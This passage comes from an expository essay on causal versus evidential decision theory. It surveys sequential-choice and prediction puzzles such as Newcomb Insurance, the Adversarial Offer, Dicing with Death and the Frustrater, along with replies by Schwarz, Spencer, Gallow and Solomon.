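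Once she has pressed the first button, however, she can no longer press neither. If she now decides not to press the second, she can be sure that the predictor expected this, and she gets $12 whether she presses it or not. Not pressing is therefore now ratifiable, and it is worth more than the $10 she expects if she decides to press. So under best-equilibrium CDT she should not press the second button, even though pressing both was the only plan the theory permitted at the start.

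This does not greatly trouble Schwarz. The principle concerns what an agent should think of a plan she has partly carried out, even if it was irrational to start it. He thinks it is more important that she be able to carry out a choosable plan from the beginning.

This can also fail, as Schwarz shows with his version of Newcomb Insurance in which the agent may let a fair coin decide how many boxes to take. The predictor is infallible about her decisions but can't foresee the toss. The coin adds two plans, whose payoffs are averages over heads and tails:

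| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Toss the coin, bet on accuracy | $75 | −$25 |
| Toss the coin, bet against | $125 | $25 |

If she is sure that she will toss the coin, she should think the two predictions equally likely. Tossing it and betting against the predictor is then worth $75, and no other plan is worth more. This is the only ratifiable plan. But if she makes the two choices in turn, best-equilibrium CDT requires her to take one box and bet on accuracy for $125, so she can't carry out the only plan she could have chosen. Permissive CDT also lets her toss the coin and bet against the predictor.

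For any given contents of the opaque box, the plan with the coin does at least as well as taking one box and betting on accuracy, even though having to make the choices separately seems to have made her better off. If the box holds $100, she can expect $125 either way. If it is empty, the coin plan is worth $25, while the other plan loses $75.

She expects more when she chooses step by step because the box is then more likely to hold $100. If she can choose a whole plan, she can't rationally settle on taking one box and betting on accuracy, since she would see that taking both and betting the other way is better. She has to settle on the coin, so there is only a 50% chance that the predictor left her any money.

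Schwarz shows that, apart from unusual cases like the one with the two doors, best-equilibrium CDT rules out carrying out a choosable plan only when control over the whole sequence would be bad news of this kind. The acts in the plan are still ratifiable when the agent chooses them one at a time, so the theory can rule them out only if a better equilibrium has become available. That equilibrium is better because it indicates better options.

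This explains the mismatch between plans and acts well, and it resembles what two-boxers say about why one-boxers end up richer. But the causalist still needs the reply about control, because the agent who takes one box and bets on accuracy carries out a causally dominated plan.

### Problems with no rational choice

Without the coin, Newcomb Insurance has no choosable plans, so it is not a counterexample to the principle that an agent can carry out any choosable plan. Schwarz calls this "a lucky coincidence". This also commits him to saying that a rational agent can face a set of options and be unable to choose any of them.

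He makes this easier to accept by distinguishing between choosing an act, which involves forming an intention, and merely performing it. If no option is ratifiable, the agent stays undecided until some process below the level of reasoning produces an act. Similarly, Joyce says that when deliberation ends in a tie, the agent "picks" an option in a way that isn't sensitive to differences in utility.

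Gallow, in *Newcomb's Problem* (edited by Arif Ahmed), finds it hard to see how CDT's advice can be good in a case where an agent must drink from one of two vials. A predictor has tried to poison the vial the agent will choose, and whichever she chooses, the prediction is 60% likely to be right. The agent can also pay a trivial sum to let a coin decide, and the predictor can't foresee how it will land. If the agent considers all three options together, she deliberates until she is evenly divided between the vials. Each then seems 50% likely to contain poison, so CDT forbids her to pay for the coin.

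Now suppose that she must first decide whether to use the coin, and will pick a vial later if she doesn't. Under CDT, she should treat her later pick as something she can predict, and since that pick has a 60% chance of killing her, she should pay for the coin. CDT therefore recommends avoiding the pick in this version but accepting it in the other. Gallow objects to this difference because in both versions her reasoning would leave the choice to a process biased towards the poison.

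The problem is worse if indecision itself harms the agent. Skyrms values a state of indecision by averaging the expected utilities of the options the agent is undecided between. In the Damascus case, this gives the undecided man an even chance of surviving. But if Death can foresee where the man will end up, the man is certain to die. He still thinks Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he would prefer to go straight to one of them. Indecision is therefore unstable, and neither city is ratifiable. In *A New Problem with Mixed Decisions*, Plommer (2015) makes the related objection that Arntzenius's approach relies on an incorrect way of calculating expected utilities in many such cases.

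In reply to Schwarz, Gallow points out that if the theory considers only the agent's probabilities for her acts, a theorem guarantees that every such problem has an equilibrium. If the theory also treats indecision as an option, it seems to require and forbid the same thing. Schwarz agrees that indecision isn't a further option, but he thinks a theory that recommends indecision must take account of any harm it causes.

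To sharpen the problem, he supposes that Death is always right about where an undecided man will end up, but only 60% reliable about outright decisions. By deciding on either city, the man has a 40% chance of living, and by staying undecided, he has none. Schwarz considers several things a causalist could say:

- every response is irrational
- the theory has no advice to give
- it is indeterminate what rationality permits
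- some further rule selects among the unstable options

He is tempted to tell the man to choose a city, even though the man will then think the other one would have been better.

This exception is hard to make without also affecting problems that have a ratifiable option. In Schwarz's next example, a traveller can go to Aleppo, Damascus or Homs, and the god Dionysos has probably predicted which. If Dionysos predicted Aleppo or Damascus, he will subject the traveller to something mildly unpleasant in that city. If he predicted Homs, he will release a gas that kills everyone in the other two cities. If the traveller goes to Homs, another god will torture him there, whatever Dionysos predicted.

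| | Expected in Aleppo | Expected in Damascus | Expected in Homs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go to Aleppo | −1 | 0 | −25 |
| Go to Damascus | 0 | −1 | −25 |
| Go to Homs | −10 | −10 | −20 |

Only Homs is ratifiable. If the traveller is sure that he will go there, the alternatives are worth −25 and Homs is worth −20. But he would probably lose only 1 by going to Aleppo or Damascus. Schwarz notes that one could defend Homs the way two-boxers defend taking both boxes, by saying that Dionysos gives rational people worse options. He also considers a rule that treats "Aleppo or Damascus" as a single broad option. That option is ratifiable as a whole and much better than Homs, so the traveller could rule out Homs and then go to either of the other cities. Schwarz doesn't settle on an answer.

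These difficulties limit what a causalist can gain by denying that CDT recommends any plan in the insurance cases. The critic can no longer accuse the agent of abandoning a plan that CDT recommended, but only because CDT recommends none. This is a defect by Schwarz's own standard. He wants decision theory to work as a set of instructions for building an ideal agent, and he says that such instructions should also cover cases where no option is ratifiable.

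Spencer and Wells draw a more radical conclusion from instability. As Neal explains, they reject decision rules that depend on a quantity to which the agent lacks "stable access". When she chooses among the plans in Newcomb Insurance, she lacks stable access to causal expected utility, because her estimate of it changes as she tries to act on it. They think the rule of maximising U is itself the problem, so better deliberation won't solve it.

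The drawback of the equilibrium reply is therefore smaller when the agent faces the choices in the insurance cases one at a time. If she conditionalises on whatever she does, each choice has at least one ratifiable option, and she can avoid the certain loss by following best-equilibrium CDT. Following it gives her no comparable protection when one of the choices has no ratifiable option, because what she does then depends on a process that the theory doesn't govern.

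## Selling boxes to a predictable buyer

Psycho Insurance requires two choices to guarantee a loss, and the loss depends on what the agent believes about the prediction. In the Adversarial Offer, which Oesterheld and Conitzer published in 2021, the buyer makes only one choice and loses money on average, whatever they believe about the prediction. Adding a second choice makes the loss certain.

### A purchase that loses money on average

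A seller offers two boxes, B1 and B2, for $1 each. The buyer may take one of them or neither, but not both. Yesterday the seller put $3 in each box that she expected him not to buy, so both boxes are full if she expected him to buy nothing. They both think she is 75% likely to be right. The buyer cares only about his average winnings, and he has no way of choosing at random that she can't foresee. After subtracting the price, the payoffs are:

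| | Seller expected B1 | Seller expected B2 | Seller expected neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy B1 | −$1 | $2 | $2 |
| Buy B2 | $2 | −$1 | $2 |
| Buy neither | $0 | $0 | $0 |

Whichever box he buys has a 25% chance of holding money, so he loses an average of $0.25 to the seller (0.25 × $3 − $1 = −$0.25). Under EDT, he should buy nothing.

CDT tells him to buy a box. Let p₁, p₂ and p₀ be his probabilities that the seller expected him to buy B1, B2 and neither. These add up to 1, and a box is full unless she expected him to buy it:

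P(money in B1) = p₀ + p₂

P(money in B2) = p₀ + p₁

These probabilities add up to 2p₀ + p₁ + p₂ = 1 + p₀, which is at least 1. So at least one of the boxes must be at least 50% likely to hold money. Since the buyer can't influence that box's contents, the expected value of buying it under CDT is at least 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50.

After paying, the buyer conditionalises on his purchase and agrees with the seller that the box is worth only $0.75. He could have predicted this, but orthodox CDT doesn't count foreseeable regret against an act.

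In Newcomb's problem, a causalist who leaves with $1,000 can say that there was nothing more to take. Here, he could have kept his dollar by buying nothing. He can reply that buying nothing is never the best option in the table, because at least one box always holds $3. He can also say, as he does about one-boxers, that people who decline get better offers, since they usually face two full boxes. But they take no money from those boxes, so the better offers can't explain why they finish ahead of him.

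### Paying to avoid Tuesday's offer

To turn the average loss into a certain one, Oesterheld and Conitzer add an earlier choice. The seller makes her prediction on Sunday and will offer the boxes on Tuesday. On Monday, she tells the buyer that for $0.20 she will cancel Tuesday's offer. She hasn't tried to predict how he will respond to this, and he can't bind himself on Monday to any course of action on Tuesday. If he follows CDT on both days, he reasons as follows:

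1. On Tuesday he will value at least one of the boxes at $0.50 or more, so he will buy one, although he may not yet know which.
2. Whichever box he buys will have only a 25% chance of holding money. Tuesday's purchase isn't one of Monday's options, so he estimates its result as an outside observer would.
3. Refusing to pay on Monday is therefore worth −$0.25, and paying is worth −$0.20.

He pays, and loses $0.20 for certain. If he had refused both offers, he would have lost nothing, whatever the seller predicted.

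His decision on Monday is sensible, given what he expects to do on Tuesday. Oesterheld and Conitzer point out that someone who followed EDT on Monday, but knew that he would follow CDT on Tuesday, would also pay. If the seller thinks he will buy a box, she should hope that he refuses to pay, because she makes $0.25 on average from the sale. They conclude that the use of CDT on Tuesday makes the Dutch book possible. A causalist can reply that later choices are not under present control, which explains why the buyer can't arrange on Monday to buy nothing. But this reply is of limited help, because on Tuesday he can simply buy nothing, and he buys a box anyway if he follows CDT.

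Oesterheld and Conitzer also think this inconsistency is harder to excuse than the familiar ones. A causalist who would pay to commit herself to one-boxing before the predictor examines her, but not afterwards, can explain the change by her loss of influence over the opaque box. Evidential decision theorists have inconsistencies of their own, which they can explain by their seeing what the boxes contain. The buyer has neither explanation for changing his view between Monday and Tuesday, because the seller has already filled the boxes by Monday and he learns nothing new about them overnight. Oesterheld and Conitzer attribute the change entirely to the way CDT treats a present choice differently from past and future ones.

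A causalist could answer that the arrival of Tuesday is the relevant change, because he can't control the purchase until then. But he has no more control over the contents of the boxes than he had on Monday, so it is hard to see why a purchase he valued at −$0.25 should now be worth at least $0.50.

Oesterheld and Conitzer acknowledge that philosophers need to do more work on what sequences of choices can show about a decision theory. Someone who distrusts all arguments based on such sequences still has to explain the original offer, which involves only one choice. Oesterheld and Conitzer also think it would be odd to accept Dutch book arguments for maximising expected utility, as many people do, and then ignore them when choosing between versions of expected utility theory.

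### How predictable the buyer has to be

The seller doesn't need to be right 75% of the time to run this scheme, which weakens the simplest defence, that nobody could predict a causalist well enough. If the buyer is sure to take one of the boxes, she could guess which with 50% accuracy by tossing a coin. Suppose she can do slightly better, with an accuracy of ½ + ε, and puts X dollars instead of $3 in the box she expects him to leave.

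The buyer thinks at least one box is 50% likely to be full, so CDT is certain to recommend a purchase if ½ × X − 1 is above zero, which means that X is above $2. The box he takes is full with a probability of only ½ − ε, so the seller profits on average if (½ − ε) × X is below $1. Both conditions hold when

2 < X < 2 / (1 − 2ε)

and some amount satisfies them whenever ε is above zero. With an accuracy of 55%, for example, she could use any amount between $2 and about $2.22. If she chose $2.10, the buyer would value one of the boxes at $0.05 or more and lose about $0.05 on average.

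People are probably too predictable to escape this. Oesterheld and Conitzer compare the offer to rock-paper-scissors, in which most players follow patterns that an opponent can exploit. They mention an online program that had reportedly played about 2.2 million rounds by October 2020 and won 61% more often than it lost.

If the buyer is a deterministic computer program and the seller has its source code, she can work out exactly what it will buy. A causalist who insists that followers of CDT are always unpredictable would have to say that no such program can follow CDT, a conclusion that Oesterheld and Conitzer find unsatisfactory. In principle, any physical agent that chooses deterministically is also predictable, since someone could copy it atom by atom and watch what the copy does.

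The seller needs a good record, but the buyer must also be unable to work out what she predicted. Neal discusses a version of Newcomb's problem in which the predictor asks the contestant only whether she is a philosophy graduate student. The contestant knows that such students nearly always take both boxes, so she can infer before deciding that the opaque box is empty. If the seller of B1 and B2 relied on a similarly obvious clue, the buyer could infer which box she expected him to choose and make $2 by buying the other. To prevent this, the seller needs information about the buyer that he lacks, or a method too complicated for him to reproduce.

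A causalist might concede that such sellers are possible but say that CDT isn't meant to deal with them. Oesterheld and Conitzer offer little argument against this reply, but they doubt that many decision theorists will want to make it. The seller's offer closely resembles Newcomb's problem, which is supposed to show CDT's advantages. And if CDT doesn't apply to predictable agents, people will still want a theory that does, especially for artificial agents that run on known code.

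### Letting a coin decide

If the buyer can choose by tossing a coin whose result the seller can't foresee, he can do much better. He will pick the box she didn't expect half the time, so he makes 0.5 × $3 − $1 = $0.50 on average.

However, CDT never requires the buyer to choose a box by tossing a coin. The value of tossing the coin is the average of the two boxes' values, so it can't exceed the value of the better box. He has a reason to consider the coin only if he values the boxes equally, and even then CDT lets him break the tie another way, such as by alphabetical order. The seller can also try to prevent ties by always adding a cent to B1.

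The buyer's odds of choosing each option also have to be even. Neal points out that a predictor can be right 80% of the time about people who choose at random, if each of them gives one option an 80% chance and the predictor can tell which. But anyone who knows his own odds can then work out the prediction. A buyer who knew he was giving B1 an 80% chance would know that B2 was full, and would do better to buy B2.

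Suppose that the buyer does toss a fair coin whenever he is indifferent. Oesterheld and Conitzer consider three ways in which the seller might respond:

- She could leave both boxes empty if she predicts that he will randomise. Even if she can't foresee the result of a toss, she may foresee his decision to make one. But if he thinks she probably expected him to randomise, he will think that both boxes are probably empty and keep his dollar.
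- She could watch him choose and remove the money if she sees him toss a coin. Randomising would then cause the boxes to be empty, so CDT would value it at about −$1. He will choose a box without the coin, as in the original offer.
- She could leave the boxes empty if she predicts that he will randomise, but otherwise put in enough money to make up for his suspicion that they are empty.

Under the third response, the seller needs more accurate predictions as the buyer grows more suspicious that both boxes are empty. Let e be the probability he assigns to this. He must then think at least one box is full with probability at least (1 − e)/2, so the seller has to put more than 2/(1 − e) dollars in a box to be sure of tempting him. If the box he buys is full 25% of the time, she profits only if the amount is below $4. Both conditions can hold only if e is below one half. If e is 40%, she could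 use $3.50, which gives him an expected gain of at least $0.05 on one box by his own estimate and still earns her about $0.12 per sale. A buyer who thinks both boxes are probably empty is safe from her unless she can predict his choice more accurately than this.

The second response doesn't have this limit, but it requires the seller to monitor how the buyer decides. Oesterheld and Conitzer see no reason to consider this less realistic than predicting his choice. In the simplest version, she only has to notice that he has taken out a coin.

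### Dicing with Death

The rules of the Adversarial Offer don't let the buyer randomise unpredictably. In 2014, Ahmed had already described a case, Dicing with Death, in which a man can pay for an unpredictable coin toss but, under CDT, shouldn't. The man is in Damascus and again has to guess where Death will be waiting. For a small fee, a merchant will toss a coin to decide where the man goes. Death can predict everything about the man, including whether he buys the toss, but not how the coin will land.

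In *Cheating Death in Damascus* (2017), Soares and Levinstein suppose that the man values his life at $1,000, that the coin costs $1, and that Death is certain to find him if he doesn't use it. By his unconditional probabilities, his chances of surviving in the two cities add up to 1, so CDT always values one of the cities at $500 or more. It values using the coin at only 0.5 × $1,000 − $1 = $499. The man therefore won't pay $1 for the coin, even though it would raise his chance of survival from zero to 50%. Soares and Levinstein find it hard to believe that even committed causalists would turn it down.

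Lu (2018), in *On Dicing with Death*, accepts this calculation but defends the refusal. The man could toss his own coin for free. He might not even need one, because a causalist who deliberates carefully ends up evenly divided between the cities and can't infer from his reasoning how he will break the tie. Ahmed's case requires Death to foresee how the man will break it, even though Death can't foresee the coin toss.

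Lu considers two ways Death might do this. Death might fit a statistical model to the man's past behaviour, but the model is unlikely to cover a first meeting with Death. Or he might simulate the man's reasoning, but the simulation would only reach the same indecision.

The second argument isn't convincing if the tie is broken by a deterministic process, because Death could simulate the process too. Soares and Levinstein assume such a process. It looks random to the man, but Death knows the outcome in advance. The computer program that Oesterheld and Conitzer describe would be just as predictable if its code included a rule for breaking ties.

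Lu also suggests that people want to buy the coin because they are thinking of a different situation. Suppose a goalkeeper saves 99% of penalties by watching the kicker's muscles and face. The kicker has a gadget that will randomise the direction of her shot at the last moment, but using it will leave her with a small scar. She should clearly use it. If the goalkeeper instead decides which way to dive when she steps onto the pitch, and then closes his eyes, Lu thinks the gadget would give her a scar and no benefit. Lu thinks Death is like this second goalkeeper, because he has already made his appointment.

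A critic will probably not share that intuition. If the second goalkeeper still saves 99% of ordinary shots but only half of those taken with the gadget, the kicker has the same statistical evidence for using the gadget as before. The only difference is that she can no longer affect which way he dives. People who think this difference decides whether she should use the gadget are likely to be two-boxers already.

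Solomon (2025), in *Risk-averse Causalists aren’t so easily frustrated*, gives a different reason for not caring about the coin. Once Death has made his appointment, each city means either certain death or certain survival for the man, and he thinks the two equally likely. The coin replaces this with an objective 50% chance of survival, which is as likely to worsen his position as to improve it. This argument assumes that the man is still evenly undecided. If he had settled on a city, he would be almost sure that Death was there, and an even chance of survival would seem much better to him.

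Schwarz's *Dicing with death* shows how much depends on what Death can foresee. He counts survival as 10 and death as 0, and compares average results on the assumption that a follower of CDT stays undecided between the cities:

| What Death can foresee | CDT | EDT |
|---|---|---|
| Neither the coin nor how indecision ends | 5 | 5 minus the fee |
| Only the coin | 5 | 0 |
| Only how indecision ends | 0 | 5 minus the fee |
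| Both | 0 | 0 |

EDT does clearly better only in the third row, which is Ahmed's case. Neither city is ratifiable there and indecision isn't stable, as in the original Damascus case when Death can foresee how indecision ends. The coin doesn't help, because once the man is sure he will buy it, he would rather go straight to a city and save the fee. CDT therefore doesn't permit any response.

Schwarz finds this awkward but not absurd, and he tests the opposite intuition with a case in which the man would lose his arms if he tossed the coin. EDT may still recommend tossing it. But if the man is confident that he will toss the coin, he should think Death is equally likely to be in either city, so he could walk straight to Aleppo with the same chance of survival and keep his arms. Schwarz suspects that people favour the coin because they assume one of the options must be rational and can see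 that the other two aren't. He also grants that the coin would come first if a further rule had to rank the unstable options by how good each would look to someone who had settled on it.

### A buyer with nothing stable to choose

The Adversarial Offer has the same instability, since none of the buyer's three options is ratifiable. If he is sure that he will take B1, he should think it at least 75% likely that B2 is full, which makes B2 worth at least $1.25. The same is true with the boxes reversed. If he is sure that he will buy nothing, he should think it 75% likely that both boxes are full, so each is again worth at least $1.25.

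A version of CDT that requires ratifiable choices therefore never tells the buyer to make the losing purchase. If he can randomise unpredictably, the only ratifiable option is to buy one box or the other with equal probability, which earns him money. But if the seller leaves both boxes empty whenever she expects him to randomise, a buyer who is sure he will randomise would rather keep his dollar, so again no option is ratifiable. He could try to make it unpredictable whether he randomises, but Oesterheld and Conitzer think that someone who relies on this could equally deny that Newcomb's problem can arise.

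Schwarz gives the most direct causalist answer to their paper in *More troublesome sequential choices*. He rejects their assumption that CDT evaluates the boxes using the buyer's beliefs before deliberation. Once the buyer settled on a box, it would no longer look best, so he can't rationally choose either one and should remain undecided. If the seller can't foresee how this indecision will end, the buyer expects to make a profit. He should then refuse to pay the $0.20 on Monday, and he will do better than someone who follows EDT and buys nothing.

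If the seller can foresee how the buyer's deliberation will end, there is no stable state of decision or indecision. Schwarz thinks that buying nothing is still intuitively better than buying a box, and if CDT could endorse this, the buyer would have no reason to pay on Monday. He also considers the possibility that rationality neither permits nor forbids any of Tuesday's options. In that case, a buyer who expects to take a box anyway should pay the $0.20. Schwarz isn't sure how bad this would be. He would worry more if CDT permitted a series of choices that added up to a certain loss, but he doesn't think it does here, since it never permits buying a box.

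This answers the Dutch book as Oesterheld and Conitzer set it up, but it leaves the buyer without advice on Tuesday. That is a serious problem for the computer program, because its designer has to make it do something when no option is stable, and the seller can read whatever rule the designer chooses. If the rule picks a box, the seller profits. A rule of buying nothing would protect the program, but the designer would need some reason other than ratifiability to choose it.

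### Whether the buyer might be the prediction

If the seller predicts by simulating the buyer, the buyer may not know whether he is the customer or the simulation. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer 2024) studies whether this uncertainty can improve CDT's advice, and in Newcomb's problem it can. If the agent thinks there is a 50% chance that she is the simulation, then taking one box has a 50% chance of causing the predictor to put in $1,000,000 and a 50% chance of costing her $1,000. The expected gain over two-boxing is $499,500, so CDT recommends one-boxing. Neal reaches a similar conclusion about predictors who are almost never wrong, because he thinks they would have to work by simulation.

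The same idea doesn't help a deterministic buyer who is offered B1 and B2. Suppose he is equally likely to be the customer or an exact simulation, and he expects to buy nothing. If he is the simulation, buying a box would only affect which boxes the seller fills, which makes no difference if the customer buys nothing. If he is the customer, both boxes are full, and buying one would gain him $2. Buying therefore looks $1 better on average than declining. But because he is deterministic, his simulation would choose the same box, and the customer would find it empty.

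The buyer does better if he and the simulation can randomise independently. His best policy is then to give each of the three options a one-third chance. He buys a box two-thirds of the time, the box he buys is full two-thirds of the time, and he makes about $0.67 on average. CDT supports this policy if he thinks he might be the simulation, because buying and declining are then equally good. Cooper and colleagues prove more generally that CDT, with suitable beliefs about who one is, allows whatever policy would have been best in advance. They also show that this result requires each instance of the agent to randomise independently. This defence of CDT therefore works only if the seller can't fully predict the buyer's choices.

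It also requires the prediction to vary smoothly with his policy. Cooper and colleagues describe a demon who poisons a bottle of wine if he expects the agent to drink it with any probability above zero. Never drinking is the best policy, but an agent who is sure she will never drink thinks the wine is safe, so she has a reason to drink it. They prove that no reasonable view about whether she might be the prediction removes this reason. A seller who empties the boxes if he sees any chance that the buyer will randomise would create the same kind of abrupt change.

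### Buying nothing out of caution

Oesterheld and Conitzer suggest a way for a causalist to decline to buy a box without giving up causal dominance. Their proof assumes that the buyer has a single probability for each prediction. A buyer with little idea of what the seller predicted might instead have imprecise probabilities, meaning a set of probability assignments that he considers reasonable. He could then judge each option by the assignment that is worst for it.

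Suppose one assignment makes it 75% likely that the seller expected him to buy B1, and another makes it 75% likely that she expected him to buy B2. On the first, B1 is 25% likely to be full, so buying it is worth −$0.25, and on the second, the same is true of B2. Buying nothing is worth $0 on any assignment, so he keeps his dollar. If he knows on Monday that he will buy nothing, he also keeps the $0.20.

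Under the rule, he still takes both boxes in Newcomb's problem. Taking one box is causally dominated, so it has the lower expected value on every probability assignment, and its worst expected value is lower too. The man in Damascus also buys the coin, as long as he takes seriously both that Death is probably in Damascus and that Death is probably in Aleppo. Each city then has a worst expected value well below $499.

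This conflicts with the principle, accepted by some philosophers, that a rational person offered two complementary bets should always take at least one. B1 and B2 are roughly complementary for the causalist, since whenever one is empty the other is full. Anyone who maximises expected utility with precise probabilities obeys the principle, and here obeying it costs him money. Seamus Bradley argues that people with imprecise probabilities shouldn't always obey it.

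The cautious buyer also has trouble making a stable choice. Once he is sure he will buy nothing, he has evidence that both boxes are full. If every assignment in his set makes this at least 75% likely, each box is worth at least $1.25 to him on even the worst of them, and he will want to buy one. To keep declining, he has to retain some assignments on which the seller probably expected a purchase, even though he is confident he won't make one and thinks she is usually right.

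Risk aversion has the same problem. Solomon uses a theory of Lara Buchak's that gives less weight to the chance of doing better than the worst outcome, and shows that it can lead a causalist to take a safe option in a related case. If the buyer squares that chance, a box that he thinks is 50% likely to be full is worth 0.5² × $3 − $1 = −$0.25, and he declines. But a box that he thinks is 75% likely to be full is worth about $0.69, so a risk-averse buyer who became sure that he would decline would change his mind and buy one.

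## Preferring the smaller guaranteed sum

The buyer pays $0.20 on Monday to cancel Tuesday's offer, although he could have faced that offer without losing anything. Spencer doesn't think that a certain loss proves irrationality, and he instead bases his argument against CDT on this kind of preference.

### The Guaranteed Principle

In Spencer's terms, a decision guarantees a sum if there is a particular option that the agent knows would pay her that sum. It forces a sum if she knows that every option would pay it. A choice between a sealed box and an envelope that she knows holds $40 guarantees $40 but doesn't force it. A choice between two such envelopes both guarantees and forces $40.

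Suppose that she cares only about money and values every dollar equally. According to the Guaranteed Principle, if she is rational, she strictly prefers a decision that guarantees a sum to any decision that forces a smaller one. Spencer derives this from the claim that a rational agent never strictly prefers to have fewer options:

1. Take a decision that forces $40 and another that differs from it only in offering extra options. A rational agent likes the second at least as much as the first.
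2. She strictly prefers the first to a decision that forces $35.
3. So she strictly prefers the second, which guarantees $40, to the one that forces $35.

People sometimes have good reason to limit their options. Spencer imagines someone with a brain lesion that makes him choose one of the worst options whenever he faces a certain kind of decision. This person should avoid such decisions, even if they include a good option. The principle therefore covers only agents who are perfectly rational and expect to remain so.

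A causalist would also pay, before the forecast, for the device that forces her to take one box in Newcomb's problem. But the device affects what the opaque box holds as well as her options, whereas Step 1 compares decisions that differ only in their options.

### The Frustrater

Spencer applies the principle to a case from his earlier paper with Wells. An envelope holds $40, and two opaque boxes, A and B, hold $100 between them. The agent may take the envelope or either box. A reliable predictor, the Frustrater, divided the $100 yesterday according to what he expected her to take:

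| | Expected A | Expected B | Expected the envelope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take A | $0 | $100 | $50 |
| Take B | $100 | $0 | $50 |
| Take the envelope | $40 | $40 | $40 |

Spencer and Wells assume that she can't choose at random, or that the Frustrater would detect this and punish her severely.

Let a, b and e be her probabilities that he expected A, B and the envelope. Then:

U(A) = b × $100 + e × $50

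U(B) = a × $100 + e × $50

The expected values of the two boxes add up to (a + b + e) × $100, which is $100, so at least one box must be worth $50 or more to her. The envelope is worth $40. Under CDT she should therefore take a box, whatever she believes about the prediction, even though the box she takes will probably be empty.

Spencer and Wells, who take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, think she should take the envelope. A causalist who takes a box can't explain why she ends up poorer by saying that other people got better offers, because people who take a box usually could have had $100 by taking the other one, while people who take the envelope usually could have had no more than $50.

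They give a realistic case with the same structure. A commuter can drive home on either of two highways or take the ferry. One highway is slightly faster than the ferry and the other is much slower, but which is which varies from day to day. She believes commuters think alike, so whichever highway she picks is likely to be the crowded one.

CDT's advice also depends on how the options are presented. Suppose the agent must first take or reject the envelope, and chooses between the boxes only if she rejects it. Spencer and Wells point out that CDT then recommends the envelope. At the first stage, her choice of box is still in the future, and she predicts that she will pick an empty one. They add that this is a different decision problem, so it doesn't answer the objection to CDT in the original one.

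### Two Rooms

In Two Rooms, the agent has to enter one of two rooms. In Room 1 she gets $35. In Room 2 she faces the Frustrater, who has already predicted what she would take there. A rational agent should prefer Room 2 because it guarantees $40.

An agent who knows that she always follows CDT prefers Room 1. She is sure that she would take a box in Room 2, but at the door she can't yet choose which one. So she asks how often she would find the money. Let e again be her probability that each box holds $50. Let h be the probability that she would pick the right box if one of them held the whole $100. Then:

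U(Room 2) = (1 − e) × h × $100 + e × $50

If the Frustrater is almost perfect, e and h are both close to zero, so Room 2 is worth almost nothing. Spencer also considers a weaker predictor, with e and h both at 20%:

U(Room 2) = 0.8 × 0.2 × $100 + 0.2 × $50 = $26

This is still less than $35. With e at 20%, she would prefer Room 2 only if h were above 31.25%.

Spencer's argument against CDT has two premises. The first is that if CDT is true, an agent who knows she always follows it is rational, so by the Guaranteed Principle she strictly prefers Room 2. The second is that such an agent strictly prefers Room 1. Spencer concludes that CDT is false.

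He thinks her mistake is being disposed to take a box in Room 2 when she could take $40. He doesn't criticise her for entering Room 1, since with that disposition she would probably leave Room 2 with nothing. In his view, a rational agent never needs to protect herself from her own way of choosing.

Spencer excused the certain loss in Ahmed's Insurance by treating the agent's earlier and later selves as players in a prisoner's dilemma. The same excuse doesn't work here. If she thinks the two boxes equally likely to hold the $100, both selves value the plans as follows:

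| Plan | Value to each self |
|---|---|
| Enter Room 1 | $35 |
| Enter Room 2 and take either box | $50 |
| Enter Room 2 and take the envelope | $40 |

Both selves rank every plan in Room 2 above entering Room 1, so a conflict between them cannot explain why she enters Room 1. She avoids Room 2 because she expects to pick the wrong box there, although CDT would count that pick as rational.

The reply from equilibrium weakens the second premise. Schwarz's reasoning about the offer of B1 and B2 implies that the agent in Room 2 should remain undecided if the Frustrater can't foresee how her indecision will end. She could then expect $50 on average from the boxes, so she should enter Room 2. If he can foresee it, she has no stable choice or stable state of indecision in Room 2, and this version of CDT recommends neither a box nor the envelope. If she expects to end up taking a box, she still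 has reason to prefer Room 1.

### Supposing that she enters Room 2

A causalist might instead question how the agent should imagine entering Room 2. Some versions of CDT use a procedure called imaging. To suppose that she performs an act, the agent moves the probability of each possibility in which she doesn't perform it to similar possibilities in which she does. If she expects to enter Room 1, then to suppose that she enters Room 2 she has to move most of the probability, and divide it between possibilities in which she takes A and possibilities in which she takes B.

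On Lewis's view, she should divide it according to how likely she already thinks each pick would be, given where the money is. Her pick then tends to match the prediction, and Spencer's results stand. But an editor suggested to him that someone might divide it equally between the two boxes. The possibilities that moved are then worth $50 on average. Those in which she was going to enter Room 2 anyway are still worth almost nothing if the Frustrater is nearly perfect. If x is her probability of entering Room 2, then:

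U(Room 2) = x × $0 + (1 − x) × $50

Room 2 now looks better to her when she expects to stay out of it and worse when she expects to go in. At x = 0.3, both rooms are worth $35 and she is indifferent. Her indifference still violates the Guaranteed Principle, which requires her to strictly prefer Room 2.

An equal division also fits the story poorly. The Frustrater predicted what she would take if she entered, and she trusts his predictions. If he expected her to take A, she should think she would probably take A, even if she never goes in.

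Gallow argues in *Decision and foreknowledge* that some alleged problems for CDT are really problems for theories of supposition. To treat Two Rooms this way, a causalist would need a theory of supposition on which Room 2 is worth more than $35 even to someone about to enter it.

### A causalist who avoids risk

Solomon defends CDT by arguing that people favour the envelope because they are averse to risk in what they ultimately value. This is different from an extra dollar mattering less to someone who already has many. He represents this aversion with Buchak's theory, again squaring the chance of doing better than the worst outcome. When an option has several possible outcomes, he multiplies each further improvement by the square of the chance of getting at least that much.

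Suppose she thinks it 50% likely that the Frustrater expected the envelope and 25% likely that he expected each box. Box A then gives her a 75% chance of at least $50 and a 25% chance of $100, so its value is:

0.75² × $50 + 0.25² × $50 = $31.25

Box B is worth the same, so she takes the $40. If she knows at the door that she would do this, she enters Room 2, as the Guaranteed Principle requires.

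Solomon says that causalists who think this kind of risk aversion is rational can adopt a version of CDT that allows it, while those who think it is irrational can dismiss the attraction of the envelope as a mistake. Joyce has claimed that the Frustrater is equivalent to Dicing with Death, but Solomon disagrees, because the envelope removes all risk and the coin does not.

The second option doesn't help with Two Rooms. As Solomon acknowledges, risk aversion doesn't obviously explain why people object to Room 1. Both the $35 and the $40 are certain, so even someone who doesn't mind risk should want the larger sum.

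The first option is also less secure than it looks, because the agent's opinion changes as she settles on the envelope. If the Frustrater is 90% reliable and his errors are evenly spread, she ends up 90% confident that he expected the envelope. Each box is then worth 0.95² × $50 + 0.05² × $50 = $45.25, so she prefers a box. Solomon calculates that deliberation ends when she is indifferent between all three options and about 85% likely to take the envelope. He thinks this is enough to explain why taking the envelope seems rational.

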